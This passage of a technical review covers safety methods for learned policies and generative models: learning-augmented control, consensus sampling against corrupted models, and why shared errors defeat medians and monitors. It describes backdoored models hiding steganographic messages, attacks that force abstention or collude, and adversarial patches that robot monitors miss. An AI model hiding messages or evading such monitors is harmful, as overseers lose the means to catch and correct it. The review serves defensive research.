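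*Learning-Augmented Control* (Li, 2025) extends the idea to nonlinear systems with limits on their states and actions. Its controller mixes the learned forecast of the next k steps with a cautious default, such as "no disturbance", and plans an action for the mixed forecast, instead of mixing actions directly. This keeps the action within the limits, provided that any action allowed under one possible forecast is allowed under all of them.

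Scoring a forecast of k steps takes k steps, so each update uses an old error:

λ_t = λ_{t−k} − β × (slope of the old forecast's loss with respect to λ),

cut off at 0 and 1. The loss is the squared error that the mixed forecast would have had, with less weight on later steps, and β sets the speed of learning. The guarantee no longer contains the variation term. Its main term is

E·D/(E + D),

where E and D are the total squared errors of the learned and the default forecasts. This is always smaller than either error. With E = 1 and D = 9 it is 0.9.

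That formula gives the loss of the best fixed mix when the two errors are unrelated. If both forecasts err in the same direction, no mix improves on the better forecast, and the loss in this example is 1. These two losses never differ by more than a factor of two, so the bound keeps the same general form.

PROP (projection pursuit policy) uses projection for Markov decision processes, a general model in which each action leads to a cost and a new state, possibly at random. In *Beyond Black-Box Advice*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2023) study two ways to set PROP's radius R.

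If the learned policy provides only an action a, the radius R is λ times the distance between a and the reference r. Projecting a onto the ball of radius R around r gives the fixed mix λa + (1 − λ)r. This mix has consistency 1 + O((1 − λ)γ) and robustness ROB + O(λγ), where γ is the size of the largest action, ROB is the fallback's own worst-case ratio, and O(·) means "at most a constant times". Li and colleagues prove that this version cannot improve on both rates at once.

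If the learned policy also predicts the remaining cost of each action, PROP can compare those predictions with what happens. Suppose the policy predicts a remaining cost of 100, the next step costs 3, and the new prediction is 105. The total has risen to 108, so the error is 8. At each step

R = distance between the two actions − (β/L) × sum of all such errors so far,

or 0 if this is negative. L is a limit on how steeply the predicted cost changes with the action. With no errors, R equals the full distance and the system executes the learned action. At a distance of 1 and β/L = 0.05, an error of 8 reduces R to 0.6. With a suitable β, this version has a consistency of 1 and a robustness of ROB plus a term that vanishes over long runs. The proof also needs a fallback under which the effects of past deviations fade, as in the example of the robot that holds its position.

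Many robot policies cannot use these improvements. A policy trained by behavioural cloning typically outputs an action without a predicted cost, and no one supplies the correct action five steps later. Li lists learning from direct action advice as future work.

### Advice that fails after a long good record

Suppose predictions are perfect for 1,000 steps and then have the wrong sign. In the simplified self-tuning rule, λ after m bad steps is (1,000 − m)/(1,000 + m). It takes 333 bad steps to fall to 0.5 and 1,000 to reach 0, and would fall more slowly after a longer good record. The theorem gives little protection here because one such reversal makes the variation term grow in proportion to the length of the run, so the bound on the ratio grows too.

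The 2025 method reacts much faster because its update depends on recent errors. Suppose the delay is five steps, β = 0.05, and the learned forecast is suddenly off by 4 while the default is off by 1 in the same direction. In a scalar version of the rule, the first update would lower λ by 1.2, so λ drops from 1 to 0 no matter how long the learned forecast had been accurate. Because of the delay, however, λ stays at 1 for the first five steps, and the controller fully follows the bad forecasts during that time. λ recovers more slowly, taking about 35 steps to pass 0.5 if the learned forecasts become perfect again.

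Li tested this on a simulated robot following a path for 200 steps. The forecasts were perfect for the first third, under attack in the middle third and perfect again afterwards. During the attack, λ dropped to nearly zero and the cost stayed close to that of a controller without forecasts, while the controller that always trusted the forecasts became unstable. Over the whole run, the adaptive method had the lowest cost of the four controllers, at 22.9 in normalized units.

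The timing of the attack may have helped the method. The attack hit two of every five steps, and with a delay of five steps the method in effect keeps five separate values of λ, each updated every fifth step. Each value was therefore updated on either only attacked forecasts or only clean ones. An attack with different timing would be a harder test.

The formal guarantee is also weaker than this result suggests, because it is relative to the best fixed λ. Suppose ignoring the forecasts has a cost of 1 per step for 200 steps, while following them has a cost of 0 per step in the first half and 100 per step in the second. The best fixed mix has a total cost of about 196, barely less than the 200 from ignoring the forecasts throughout. Following the forecasts for the first half and then ignoring them would reduce the total to 100.

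An early overestimate of cost can also make PROP slow to reduce a failing policy's influence. While the learned policy has full control, the sum of its errors equals the cost so far plus the predicted remaining cost, minus the cost predicted at the start. If the policy first predicts a total cost of 500 and its estimate of the total later falls to 400, the sum is −100. If the policy then starts to fail, the first 100 units of unexpected cost only bring the sum back to zero, so they do not reduce its influence.

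With the falling λ from the 2022 paper, a late failure of the learned policy does no harm because the fallback has already taken over. But the system also misses the policy's good advice between the takeover and the failure. A real machine is almost never exactly at its target, so with any fixed α the learned policy soon loses all influence.

### Biased errors

Projection does not protect against a bias smaller than its radius. If a sticker shifts every learned action by 10 centimetres and R is 15 centimetres, the shift passes through unchanged whenever the fallback matches the correct action. A fixed mix reduces the shift to λ times 10 centimetres but applies it at every step.

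Self-tuning does better because its full formula accounts for how errors in the same direction accumulate. Suppose 90 percent of an error carries over from one step to the next, and the true disturbances vary randomly around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If the predictions have random errors of the same size, λ settles at 0.5. If every prediction is too high by exactly 1, λ settles at 0.05. The controller then avoids most of the harm, but it also largely ignores predictions that would be exact if it subtracted 1 from each. It can't make that correction because a single trust parameter can only shrink a prediction, not shift it.

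With the earlier settings, a policy in PROP that underestimates its cost by 0.1 per step loses all influence after 200 steps. Random errors of that size would typically take about 40,000 steps to have the same effect. A policy that overestimates its cost never loses influence, even if its actions are poor.

The cost guarantee of the 2022 method does not cover a policy with a constant bias. It requires the learned action to differ from the best one by at most ε‖x‖, so the error must shrink to zero as the state x approaches the target. A policy that always steers 2 degrees too far to the right violates this condition, however large ε is. The system's stability after the handover does not depend on the condition, because λ is 0 by then.

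All methods that learn λ also need an accurate record of what happened. If one miscalibrated sensor supplies both the forecast and the later measurement, the two agree, so λ stays high. Li assumes measurements are perfect once the delay has passed and identifies noisy measurements as an open problem.

### When the fallback is poor

Robustness is limited by the quality of the fallback. If a fallback is only guaranteed to stay within five times the optimum (ROB = 5), PROP's guarantee is roughly the same when its advice is bad. In the 2025 method, the main term of the bound can rise to D, the squared error of the default forecast, so a default that is twice as far off allows four times the loss.

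A poor fallback does the most harm when λ can only fall, because the system can never return to the learned policy. The bound for this case contains (1 − λ) times a constant for the fallback, where λ is the value at which trust settles. That constant grows with 1/(1 − ρ)², where ρ is the fraction of an error that remains after each step. A fallback that removes half of an error per step contributes a factor of 4, and one that removes 10 percent contributes 100. Even with the system's other constants at their smallest values in natural units, the guarantee for the second fallback is 400 times the optimum. This bound shows that the loss is finite but is far too loose for choosing a fallback or a value of α.

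These ratios also describe total cost, which a single crash in a long run may hardly change. A blend of two safe actions can be unsafe, as can their coordinate-wise median, so a monitor needs to check the blended action.

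## Combining probability distributions and abstaining

Medians and blends work on actions made of numbers, but texts and programs have no middle value. If three models each write a correct program for the same task, taking the middle character at each position produces gibberish. Images consist of numbers, but the pixel-by-pixel median of three pictures of a meadow, each with a horse in a different place, may contain no horse.

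A rule can instead combine the probabilities that models assign to an output, because these are numbers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of a text's tokens gives the chance that the model would have written that text. Three models can therefore score the same text even if only one of them wrote it.

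*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) uses the probabilities that models assign to an output to guard against harm that nobody can find by inspecting it. A model might hide a secret message in an ordinary-looking picture (steganography) or plant a subtle vulnerability in a long program, and inspection provably cannot detect some of these. But a model that has hidden a message in a picture usually gives that picture a much higher probability than other models do.

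### The pointwise median

The simplest way to combine several models is to pick one at random and use its output. This is called a mixture, and each output's probability is the average of the probabilities the models give it. Like the mean of several actions, a mixture is sensitive to a single bad member. If one of three models is bad, a third of the outputs will come from it.

The pointwise median takes the median of the probabilities for each output separately, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In this example there are only three possible outputs, and X is harmful:

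| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 (corrupted) | Mixture | Median | Median, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.40 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.327 | 0.39 | 0.4875 |
| X | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.340 | 0.01 | 0.0125 |

The mixture produces X 34 percent of the time and the median only 1.25 percent.

The risk of a model is the probability that its output is harmful. The overlap Δ of the safe models is what remains if we take the smallest probability that any of them gives to each output and add these up. It is 1 for identical models and 0 for models that never produce the same output. Here it is 0.40 + 0.39 + 0.01 = 0.80. Kalai and colleagues prove that if most of the models are safe,

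risk of the median ≤ (sum of the safe models' risks)/Δ.

In the example, the bound is 0.02/0.80, or 2.5 percent. The proof resembles the one for the clean range. With a safe majority, the median for each output lies between the smallest and largest probabilities that the safe models assign to it. The medians of the harmful outputs therefore add up to at most the sum of the safe models' risks, and the medians of all outputs add up to at least Δ. Dividing the sum of the risks by Δ gives the bound.

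Rescaling is easy with three outputs, but nobody can list every possible text, and there is no known efficient way to sample from the median distribution. The bound also depends on how much the safe models overlap, and a user cannot calculate this without knowing which models are safe.

### Consensus sampling

Consensus sampling avoids both problems by sometimes returning nothing. The user supplies k models, the number s of them assumed to be safe, and a maximum number of rounds R. The algorithm then works as follows:

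1. Pick one of the k models at random and let it produce a candidate output y.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to y, and sort these from smallest to largest.
3. Accept y with probability (average of the s smallest)/(average of all k).
4. If y fails this test, start again. After R failures, abstain.

With s = 2 in the example, output A has probabilities 0, 0.40 and 0.60. The two smallest average 0.20 and all three average 0.333, so the algorithm accepts A 60 percent of the time (0.20/0.333). For X, the two averages are 0.01 and 0.34, so it accepts X only 3 percent of the time. The corrupted model's high probability for X raises the average of all three, which makes acceptance less likely.

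The risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. The chance that a round ends with a given output y is the chance of drawing y times the chance of accepting it. The chance of drawing y is the average of all k probabilities, which is also the denominator in step 3, so the two cancel and leave the average of the s smallest probabilities. That is never more than the average over any s models, including the s safest. Summing over all harmful outputs shows that the risk from one round is at most the average risk of the s safest models, so the risk from R rounds is at most R times that.

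The argument holds for every set of outputs and every group of s models, so nobody has to define "harmful" or know which models are safe. If each safe model has a one-in-a-million risk of producing a harmful output, the risk over ten rounds is at most one in 100,000, whatever the other models do.

The same reasoning limits hidden messages. Kalai and colleagues show that the unsafe models can only affect which of R samples from the safe models is returned, or whether the system abstains. That choice can carry at most log₂(R + 1) bits, or about 2.3 bits for R = 4. The limit applies to each response, so in the worst case a 67-bit message could still leak over 29 responses.

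### How often it abstains

Let Z be the chance that a round ends in acceptance. The algorithm abstains if all R rounds fail, which happens with probability (1 − Z)^R. In the example Z is 0.405, so the algorithm abstains 60 percent of the time with one round, 13 percent with four and 0.6 percent with ten.

If most models are safe, there is a limit to how far a corrupted model can lower Z. Suppose two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2. For any output, the second-smallest of the three probabilities is at least the smaller of the two safe ones, so the average of the two smallest is at least half of that. Summing over all outputs gives Z ≥ 0.2/2 = 0.1, so the algorithm abstains after R rounds with probability at most 0.9^R. This bound falls below 1 percent at 44 rounds.

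The risk can be lower than 44 times the safe average. The chance that an accepted output is harmful is the same in every round and is at most the safe average divided by Z, so when Z is at least 0.1, the risk is at most 10 times the safe average. Kalai and colleagues also prove that no rule can improve on both the abstention rate and the worst-case risk factor at once. In particular, a rule that never abstains has a worst-case factor of at least 1/Z.

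### A small test with images

Kalai and colleagues tested the algorithm on images from Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates pictures from tokens. Two of the three sources were ordinary samples. The third used the same model but hid a made-up 20-digit credit card number in every picture. They ran 30 prompts, such as "a lighthouse during a storm", with s = 2.

A plain mixture never abstains, and it returns an unsafe picture a third of the time because one of the three sources always hides a number. Consensus sampling returned no unsafe picture at any setting of R, and it abstained less often as R rose:

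| Rounds allowed (R) | Prompts without a picture, out of 30 | Abstention rate | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 37% | 20% to 56% |
| 2 | 7 | 23% | 10% to 42% |
| 3 | 3 | 10% | 2% to 27% |
| 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 12% |

Zero unsafe images in 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to 12 percent. The test was also about as easy as it could be. The two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, which models from two different companies would not do. The unsafe source gave its own picture a probability of 1 and everything else 0, which made it very easy to detect.

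Under these conditions the formula gives Z = 0.5 and abstention rates of 50, 25, 12.5 and 6 percent. The measured rates are consistent with these, and the zero at R = 4 is probably luck. Kalai and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check. It confirms that the arithmetic works on real image probabilities, but it gives little evidence of how the method would handle an attacker who tries to resemble the safe models.

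### One learned model and one trusted reference

A system with one learned policy and one fallback can compare the probabilities they give to an action if both choose their actions at random from known distributions, even though two policies cannot form a majority. The idea comes from *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023), which aimed to stop a model from reproducing a copyrighted work by comparing it with models that had never seen that work.

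One algorithm draws y from the learned model and accepts it with probability min(1, c·p_ref(y)/p_learned(y)), where c is a limit that the user chooses. If it rejects y, it draws again. If it accepts a share ν of the draws, an output can become up to c/ν times as likely as under the reference, or 40 times as likely when c = 4 and ν = 0.1.

Sampling the reference after a rejection gives a bound that does not depend on ν. The following is a derivation from their acceptance test, not a theorem in their paper. The final output can be y in two ways:

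- The learned model proposes y and the test accepts it. This has probability min(p_learned(y), c·p_ref(y)), which is at most c·p_ref(y).
- The test rejects the learned model's proposal and the reference then produces y. If ρ is the total chance of a rejection, this has probability ρ·p_ref(y), which is at most p_ref(y).

Together these are at most (c + 1)·p_ref(y), so no output, and no set of harmful outputs, is more than c + 1 times as likely as under the reference.

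Suppose a learned policy chooses a good manoeuvre half the time and a dangerous one the other half. The reference policy chooses them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.001, and otherwise waits. With c = 4, the test always accepts the good manoeuvre and accepts the dangerous one 0.8 percent of the times it is proposed. If the system samples from the reference after each rejection, it takes the dangerous manoeuvre 0.45 percent of the time instead of 50 percent. Drawing again from the learned policy until a manoeuvre is accepted would give 0.79 percent.

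The rule treats an excellent action the same as a dangerous one if the reference would rarely take either. If the good manoeuvre had also had a reference probability of 0.001, the system would almost never have used it. Kalai and colleagues accept the same loss in consensus sampling, because an output that only one model favours may be exceptionally good or deliberately harmful. They cite Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that became an American standard and turned out to contain a deliberate backdoor.

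The bound also gives a way to choose c. If the reference has a risk of one in 10,000 and the user tolerates one in 1,000, then c = 9 is safe. This is a worst-case choice, and a larger c may be safe too.

In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) set the limit from data instead. They record the safe policy's actions and which of them broke a rule, then weight each record according to how likely the new policy is to take that action. Starting from a low limit, they raise it until the estimated risk, plus a margin, reaches the user's tolerance. Their method rescales the capped probabilities instead of falling back on the reference.

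In a simulated design task modelled on biological sequences, the unrestricted policy soon produced infeasible sequences more than 80 percent of the time. Moderate limits kept this rate under control and led to slightly better designs, probably because the search wasted fewer attempts. But the guarantee is an average over situations and possible calibration data, so it does not certify any particular action. It also assumes that the situations themselves do not change.

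### What happens over many steps

If a system applies the ratio rule at every step, the factors multiply, so a sequence of T actions can be up to (c + 1)^T times as likely as under the reference. With c = 1 and T = 20, that is about a million times as likely.

This matters when the danger lies in a combination of individually harmless steps, as in a text that spells out a password. If single actions are dangerous on their own, the total risk is at most the sum of the risks at each step. If the reference has a risk of at most one in a million in every state, then with c = 4 the risk over 1,000 steps is at most 1,000 × 5 in a million, or 0.5 percent. But the reference has to be that safe in every state the learned policy might reach, including states the reference would never enter by itself. Simplex solves the same problem by keeping the system in recoverable states.

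The multiplied bound is smaller when the two policies nearly agree. The exact factor per step is at most c + ρ, where ρ is the chance of a rejection. At c = 1, ρ is 1 minus the overlap of the two policies. If that overlap is 0.99 at every step, the factor is at most 1.01 per step and about 7 over 200 steps.

He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, control the accumulation with a budget for how far a whole text may depart from a small model trained only on openly licensed text. At each token they take a weighted geometric mean of the small model's probabilities and those of a powerful model. They measure how far the result departs from the small model, using the average logarithm of the probability ratio, and subtract that from the budget. Tokens on which the models agree use little of the budget, so the unused allowance carries over to later tokens.

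The smallest allowance tested, 0.1 per token, adds up to 20 over 200 tokens. If the logarithms are to base 2, this total corresponds to a factor of about a million. The guarantee also applies to an average, so individual texts can exceed the limit.

The measured results were much better than such a bound suggests. With Llama 3.1 70B as the powerful model, the method removed at least 75 percent of the excess copying from novels. In short biographies, 53 percent of its claims were still correct, compared with 9 percent for the small model alone.

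### Where the assumptions fail

Long outputs are the most serious difficulty for consensus sampling, because small differences in style can almost eliminate the overlap between models. Suppose two safe models make a series of independent choices between two equally good wordings. One chooses the first wording 60 percent of the time, and the other chooses it 40 percent of the time. Their overlap is 0.8 for a single choice, about 0.04 after 100 choices, and about 0.00005 after 400. If a third, corrupted model gives zero probability to everything the safe models write, then with 400 choices the algorithm accepts one of the safe models' outputs about once in 37,000 rounds.

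A model's choices within a text depend on each other. A model given a text that begins in British spelling will usually continue in it, even if it would have started with American spelling. This slows the loss of overlap, but Kalai and colleagues still expect very little overlap between independently trained models. They suggest having large models give hints to a small trusted model, which writes the final text. They also suggest using consensus sampling for short, tightly specified answers. Consensus sampling would therefore suit a policy that chooses between staying in lane, changing lanes and braking much better than one that writes long programs.

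A corrupted model can also try to force abstention by giving zero probability to everything the others produce. The overlap bound limits the effect of this attack when most of the models are safe and s is set accordingly, but at s = 1 the attack works completely. In the earlier example, outputs A and B would never pass, because the smallest of the three probabilities for each is zero. Only X could pass, about once in 100 rounds. The risk bound would still hold because the algorithm almost always abstains, but every answer it did give would be harmful.

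The algorithm cannot test whether s, the assumed number of safe models, is correct. If two of the three models in the example always produce X but the user sets s = 2, the algorithm accepts X three times out of four. With four rounds, it returns X 94 percent of the time. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in two separate models, which may be difficult. But Kalai and colleagues note that a single jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training, often works on many models, so the measured overlap of language models' mistakes matters as much as the number of models.

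### Answering instead of abstaining

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (December 2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which always gives an answer. It argues that abstention is unacceptable for ordinary work such as mathematics or medical questions. The first R rounds are the same as before, except that the algorithm stores every rejected candidate. If all rounds fail, it takes the s candidates that came closest to acceptance, or all R if R < s. For each one, it adds up the k − s largest probabilities the models gave it, then returns the candidate with the highest total.

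The paper proves that the risk is at most

R × (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)^R × (risk of the final choice).

It describes the second term as negligible for large R, but that is true only if R is much larger than 1/Z. With the 400 wording choices above, there would be a 97 percent chance that all of 1,000 rounds fail, so the guarantee would depend almost entirely on the final choice.

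That choice can favour a corrupted model. In the three-output example with s = 2, the new version returns whichever of the two candidates has the highest probability under any single model, and the corrupted model gives X a probability of 1. With four rounds, ordinary consensus sampling returns X 2.2 percent of the time and abstains 13 percent of the time. The new version never abstains but returns X 7.2 percent of the time. Continuing with ordinary rounds until one succeeds would return X 2.5 percent of the time and take two or three rounds on average. The new version is therefore useful mainly when Z is so small that waiting is impractical.

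*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* reports a large improvement in the "safe rate", the share of runs that end with an answer from a safe model. Abstaining lowers this rate. The last column below shows what remains after subtracting safe answers and abstentions.

| Setting | Method | Safe rate (%) | Abstention (%) | Answers from unsafe models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe majority | Consensus sampling | 20.4 | 71.8 | 7.8 |
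| Safe majority | Reliable version | 82.9 | 0 | 17.1 |
| Half the models unsafe | Consensus sampling | 15.8 | 72.5 | 11.7 |
| Half the models unsafe | Reliable version | 81.5 | 0 | 18.5 |
| Unsafe models collude | Consensus sampling | 1.5 | 83.0 | 15.6 |
| Unsafe models collude | Reliable version | 67.9 | 0 | 32.1 |

The new version returns far more answers from safe models, and under collusion a far larger share of its answers comes from them. But it also returns unsafe models' answers more often in every setting, about twice as often when the models collude. The experiments simulated unsafe models by altering the probabilities of real ones and did not test whether any answer was harmful.

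Whether the extra risk is worth accepting depends on what happens after the system abstains. There is much less reason to accept it for a robot that can hand over control to a working fallback than for a chatbot that would leave its user without an answer.

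## Why agreement fails against systematic errors

A median can reject a bad proposal only if it differs from the others. When a common cause changes all the learned proposals in the same way, they still agree, so the median doesn't remove the error.

In the warehouse example, the fallback (standing still) had a weight of 0.4, and five learned copies with a weight of 0.12 each proposed 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 9.0 metres per second, so the weighted median was 1.0. Suppose a miscalibrated sensor adds 5 to every learned proposal, to give 6.0, 6.1, 6.2, 6.3 and 14.0. The running total of the weights is 0.4 at the fallback and passes half at 6.0, where it reaches 0.52, so the cart drives at 6.0 metres per second, or about 22 kilometres per hour. The fallback's action is still right, but all five copies propose higher speeds, and their combined weight of 0.6 exceeds the fallback's 0.4.

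The weighted mean does better than the median in this case. It rises only from 1.63 to 4.63, because the fallback's 40 percent weight removes 40 percent of the shift. A median does not depend on how far the other values lie from it. This protects it from a single outlier, but it also prevents a correct fallback far below the five copies from bringing the median back down.

A shift of −5 would leave the cart standing still, but only by luck. The faulty copy's 9.0 would become 4.0, which is still above the fallback, so the copies would disagree about the direction. If that copy had output a sensible 1.4 instead, the cart would reverse at 3.6 metres per second.

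### The common-shift theorem

Jiang states the general result. Let a₁, …, a_M be the proposals for one moment, and let b be an error that a common cause adds to each of them. A measure of disagreement S is shift-invariant if

S(a₁ + b, …, a_M + b) = S(a₁, …, a_M)

for every b. The theorem is that a common shift leaves every such measure unchanged, however large the shift is. The proof is simply the definition, so the interesting question is which measures it covers. The range of the proposals, their variance and the distance between any two of them are all shift-invariant. So are most of the published monitors that Jiang examined, which look for trouble by comparing a robot's overlapping plans.

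If every proposal moves by b, the mean, median, medoid and any quantile also move by exactly b. The distance between each proposal and the merged action stays the same, so a monitor that compares the newest plan with the merged one cannot detect the shift. If each error consists of a common part and an individual part, these aggregation rules can reduce only the individual part. In the cart example, the median removes the broken copy's extra error of 8 metres per second but keeps the error of 5 metres per second that all the copies share.

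The theorem assumes that every proposal shifts, but the cart's fallback stayed at 0. A monitor that compared the copies with the fallback would have measured a gap growing from 1.0 to 6.0. Jiang points out that the theorem does not cover such comparisons with an outside reference. Their weakness is that the gap also grows when the learned policy has a good reason to drive fast.

If a rule selects one proposal by some other criterion, as the trained selector of Weng and colleagues does, its output may shift by an amount other than b. But it can only return one of the proposals, all of which are wrong.

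A common cause can also multiply the proposals instead of adding to them. If a fault doubles every proposed speed, the four sensible copies propose between 2.0 and 2.6 instead of between 1.0 and 1.3, and their range doubles from 0.3 to 0.6. A monitor could in principle detect the wider range, though 0.6 may be ordinary in another part of the warehouse. A monitor that divides the disagreement by the size of the movement would miss the fault, because both have doubled.

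### A patch that the monitors miss

An adversarial patch fixed in the scene looks much the same in every image, so it shifts every overlapping plan in almost the same way. This is why the mean and the median both reached only 19 percent success under Jiang's patch.

Jiang also rebuilt two published monitors to test whether they would at least raise an alarm. TIDE compares each new plan with the merged plan, and ACC divides the difference between two successive plans by the range of movement within a plan. He set their alarm thresholds from 500 clean runs, using each method's own rule. With a patch that had cut the success rate to 4 percent, TIDE never raised an alarm, and ACC raised one in 2 percent of runs.

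The two monitors scored a randomly chosen attacked run higher than a randomly chosen clean run 85 to 96 percent of the time. The patch is therefore not a perfect common shift, but the disagreement it leaves is too small to cross the threshold. A lower threshold would catch more of these failures but also stop more healthy runs.

An attack on every image can still be detected, even though it leaves no clean plans for comparison. Jiang optimized a separate disturbance for each image, which reduced success to zero on the can task and to 18 percent on the nut task. On the can task, both monitors raised an alarm in 98 percent of runs. On the nut task, ACC did so in 92 percent and TIDE in 30 percent.

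The separate disturbances pushed the plans in similar directions but by different amounts. Suppose the cart's four sensible copies shift by 3, 4, 6 and 7 instead of by 5 each. They then propose 4.0, 5.1, 7.2 and 8.3, and their range grows from 0.3 to 4.3. The median is still not a safe speed, but the disagreement is obvious, so the system can hand over to the fallback. A monitor can therefore be useful even when every proposal is wrong, as long as the errors differ in size.

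The developers of such monitors know about this gap. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) introduced STAC, which measures how much a policy's distribution of actions changes from one plan to the next. It uses STAC only for erratic behaviour and adds a separate model that checks video of the robot for task progress. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes failures of progress as undetectable by STAC and less urgent than erratic failures. The lower urgency seems right for an arm that keeps reaching for the wrong shelf, but not for a cart driving steadily at 6 metres per second.

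Language models show the same pattern. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models factual questions and drew 15 extra answers to each. They called an error self-consistent if all the answers had the same wrong meaning. A detector that treats variation as a warning sign could tell wrong answers from right ones in 82 to 92 percent of pairs when the wrong answers varied, but in only 36 to 54 percent when the errors were self-consistent. Guessing would score 50 percent. The detector can do worse than guessing because right answers sometimes vary, while self-consistent errors never do. Among the models tested, which date from 2024, larger ones made fewer of the errors that vary but about as many self-consistent ones.

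### When only some errors are shared

Most policies share some causes of error and not others. A common way to describe the loss is the effective number of voters. If n votes each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Independent votes would have variance σ²/n, so the correlated group is as steady as

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent voters. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives the example of a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1, who are worth about ten. The number can never exceed 1/ρ, however many voters join. Real values can be low: Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine language models grading the same items were worth 2.18 votes, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts ten such judges at 3.51.

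The formula describes how much the share of votes fluctuates, not how often the majority is wrong. Aksu proves what happens to the majority's error as the group grows, assuming that shared circumstances determine each voter's accuracy and that voters err independently once those circumstances are fixed. If each voter is more accurate than a coin toss in all circumstances, the majority's error still goes to zero, but more slowly. Otherwise, it settles at the probability of the circumstances in which the voters are worse than a coin toss, and adding voters cannot lower it further.

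Two groups with the same correlation can therefore have very different limits. In both of the following groups, each voter is right 80 percent of the time, the correlation is 0.14, and the effective number is at most 7:

| Group | Circumstances | Majority error with very many voters |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes weak | 95 percent accurate in half of all cases, 65 percent accurate in the rest | 0 |
| Occasionally misled | 85 percent accurate in nine cases out of ten, 35 percent accurate in the tenth | 10 percent |

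Seven independent voters, each 80 percent accurate, would produce a wrong majority 3.3 percent of the time, which matches neither group. The safety of a majority depends on how often a common cause makes most of the policies wrong at once, and an engineer can't determine that from the average correlation alone.

The next example has nine policies that choose between two actions, and each policy fails in 5 percent of decisions. If the failures are independent, at least five of the nine fail together with probability

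Σ C(9, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95⁹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 5 to 9,

which is about 3 in 100,000. Now suppose a common cause accounts for a tenth of each policy's failures. In 0.5 percent of decisions it makes all nine fail, and in the others each fails independently 4.5 percent of the time, so each policy's own failure rate is still 5 percent. The probability of a wrong majority is then

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.00002,

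or about 5 in 1,000, which is 150 times as high. Almost all of it comes from the common cause. Replacing the nine policies with 99 would remove the 2 in 100,000 and leave the 5 in 1,000. The group is still ten times as reliable as one policy, but it can't do better than that while a tenth of the failures are shared.

The effective number of policies would have been misleading here too. The correlation between two policies' failures is about 0.095, which makes the nine policies equivalent to about five independent ones by this measure. Five independent policies would produce a wrong majority about once in 900 decisions, but these nine do so about once in 200.

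### Unanimity as a warning sign

In the same example, all nine policies are right in 65.6 percent of decisions and all nine are wrong in 0.5 percent, so a unanimous decision is wrong about 8 times in 1,000. The policies split on the remaining third of decisions. Only about 6 in 100,000 of these split decisions are wrong, because the policies split only when the common cause is absent. Five-to-four votes are the riskiest splits, with about 4.5 percent wrong, but they occur in only about 4 in 10,000 decisions. An engineer who sends only these votes to a human would therefore catch fewer than 1 in 200 of the wrong decisions.

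The votes most worth checking depend on how severe the shared failure is. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) calculates this exactly for nine simulated workers. Each worker is wrong 20 percent of the time in ordinary cases, and one case in ten involves a shared failure, such as a misleading document they have all read. Without shared failures, the majority would be wrong 1.96 percent of the time.

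| Workers' error rate during a shared failure | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Majority wrong, all cases | 11.57% | 11.75% |
| Majority wrong, unanimous cases | 10.00% | 24.28% |
| Share of cases checked | 26.15% | 24.06% |
| Error after checking the closest votes | 7.93% | 9.98% |
| Error after checking at random | 9.06% | 9.41% |
| Error after checking where the expected gain is largest | 7.93% | 6.73% |

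The last three rows assume a checker that is wrong 2 percent of the time. When the severity of shared failures is 80 percent, the best plan is to check close votes. At 90 percent, that plan is worse than checking at random, and the best plan is to check unanimous votes first. A fairly small change in severity is therefore enough to reverse the advice. These numbers come from a model, not from measured workers, so a real team would have to estimate the severity from cases where it knows the right answer.

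### Why no better formula can help

Suppose the right speed in a clear aisle is 6 metres per second and all the copies propose about 6. In a crowded aisle the right speed is 1, but a sensor fault adds 5 to every proposal, so the copies again propose about 6. A rule whose only inputs are these proposals receives the same numbers in both aisles and must return the same speed. Returning 6 endangers people in the crowded aisle, while returning 1 is needlessly slow in the clear one. Adding copies or changing the formula doesn't help, because the proposals don't contain the information that distinguishes the two aisles.

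The best such a rule can do is bet on the more common situation, which for reasonably good policies means following a unanimous vote. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculate how often that bet fails. In their model, each voter's error depends on a hidden score that is partly common to all voters and partly its own. The scores follow a normal distribution, and any two of them have correlation ρ. With infinitely many voters of accuracy α, the best possible rule still errs with probability

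Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For voters that are each wrong 5 percent of the time, this is about one in ten million at ρ = 0.1, one in 2,000 at 0.25 and one in 100 at 0.5. A weak common influence is therefore harmless in this model, and a strong one cancels most of the benefit of voting. (The ρ here is the correlation of the hidden scores, so it isn't interchangeable with the ρ in the effective number of voters.) The remaining error doesn't come from a badly chosen rule, since the formula already assumes the best one.

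A rule that follows unanimous proposals when they are right also follows them when they are wrong, unless it uses information from outside the proposals or limits how far the proposals can move the output.

Outside information can be a measured distance to the nearest person, the model in a Simplex monitor, or a second system with different weaknesses. Tan and colleagues tested the use of a second system. They trained a small detector to recognize a language model's wrong answers from its internal activity. On one model's self-consistent errors in science questions, the detector ranked 82.5 percent of pairs correctly. This rose to 87.9 percent when the detector also used the internal activity of a larger model from another developer, which had read the same answers.

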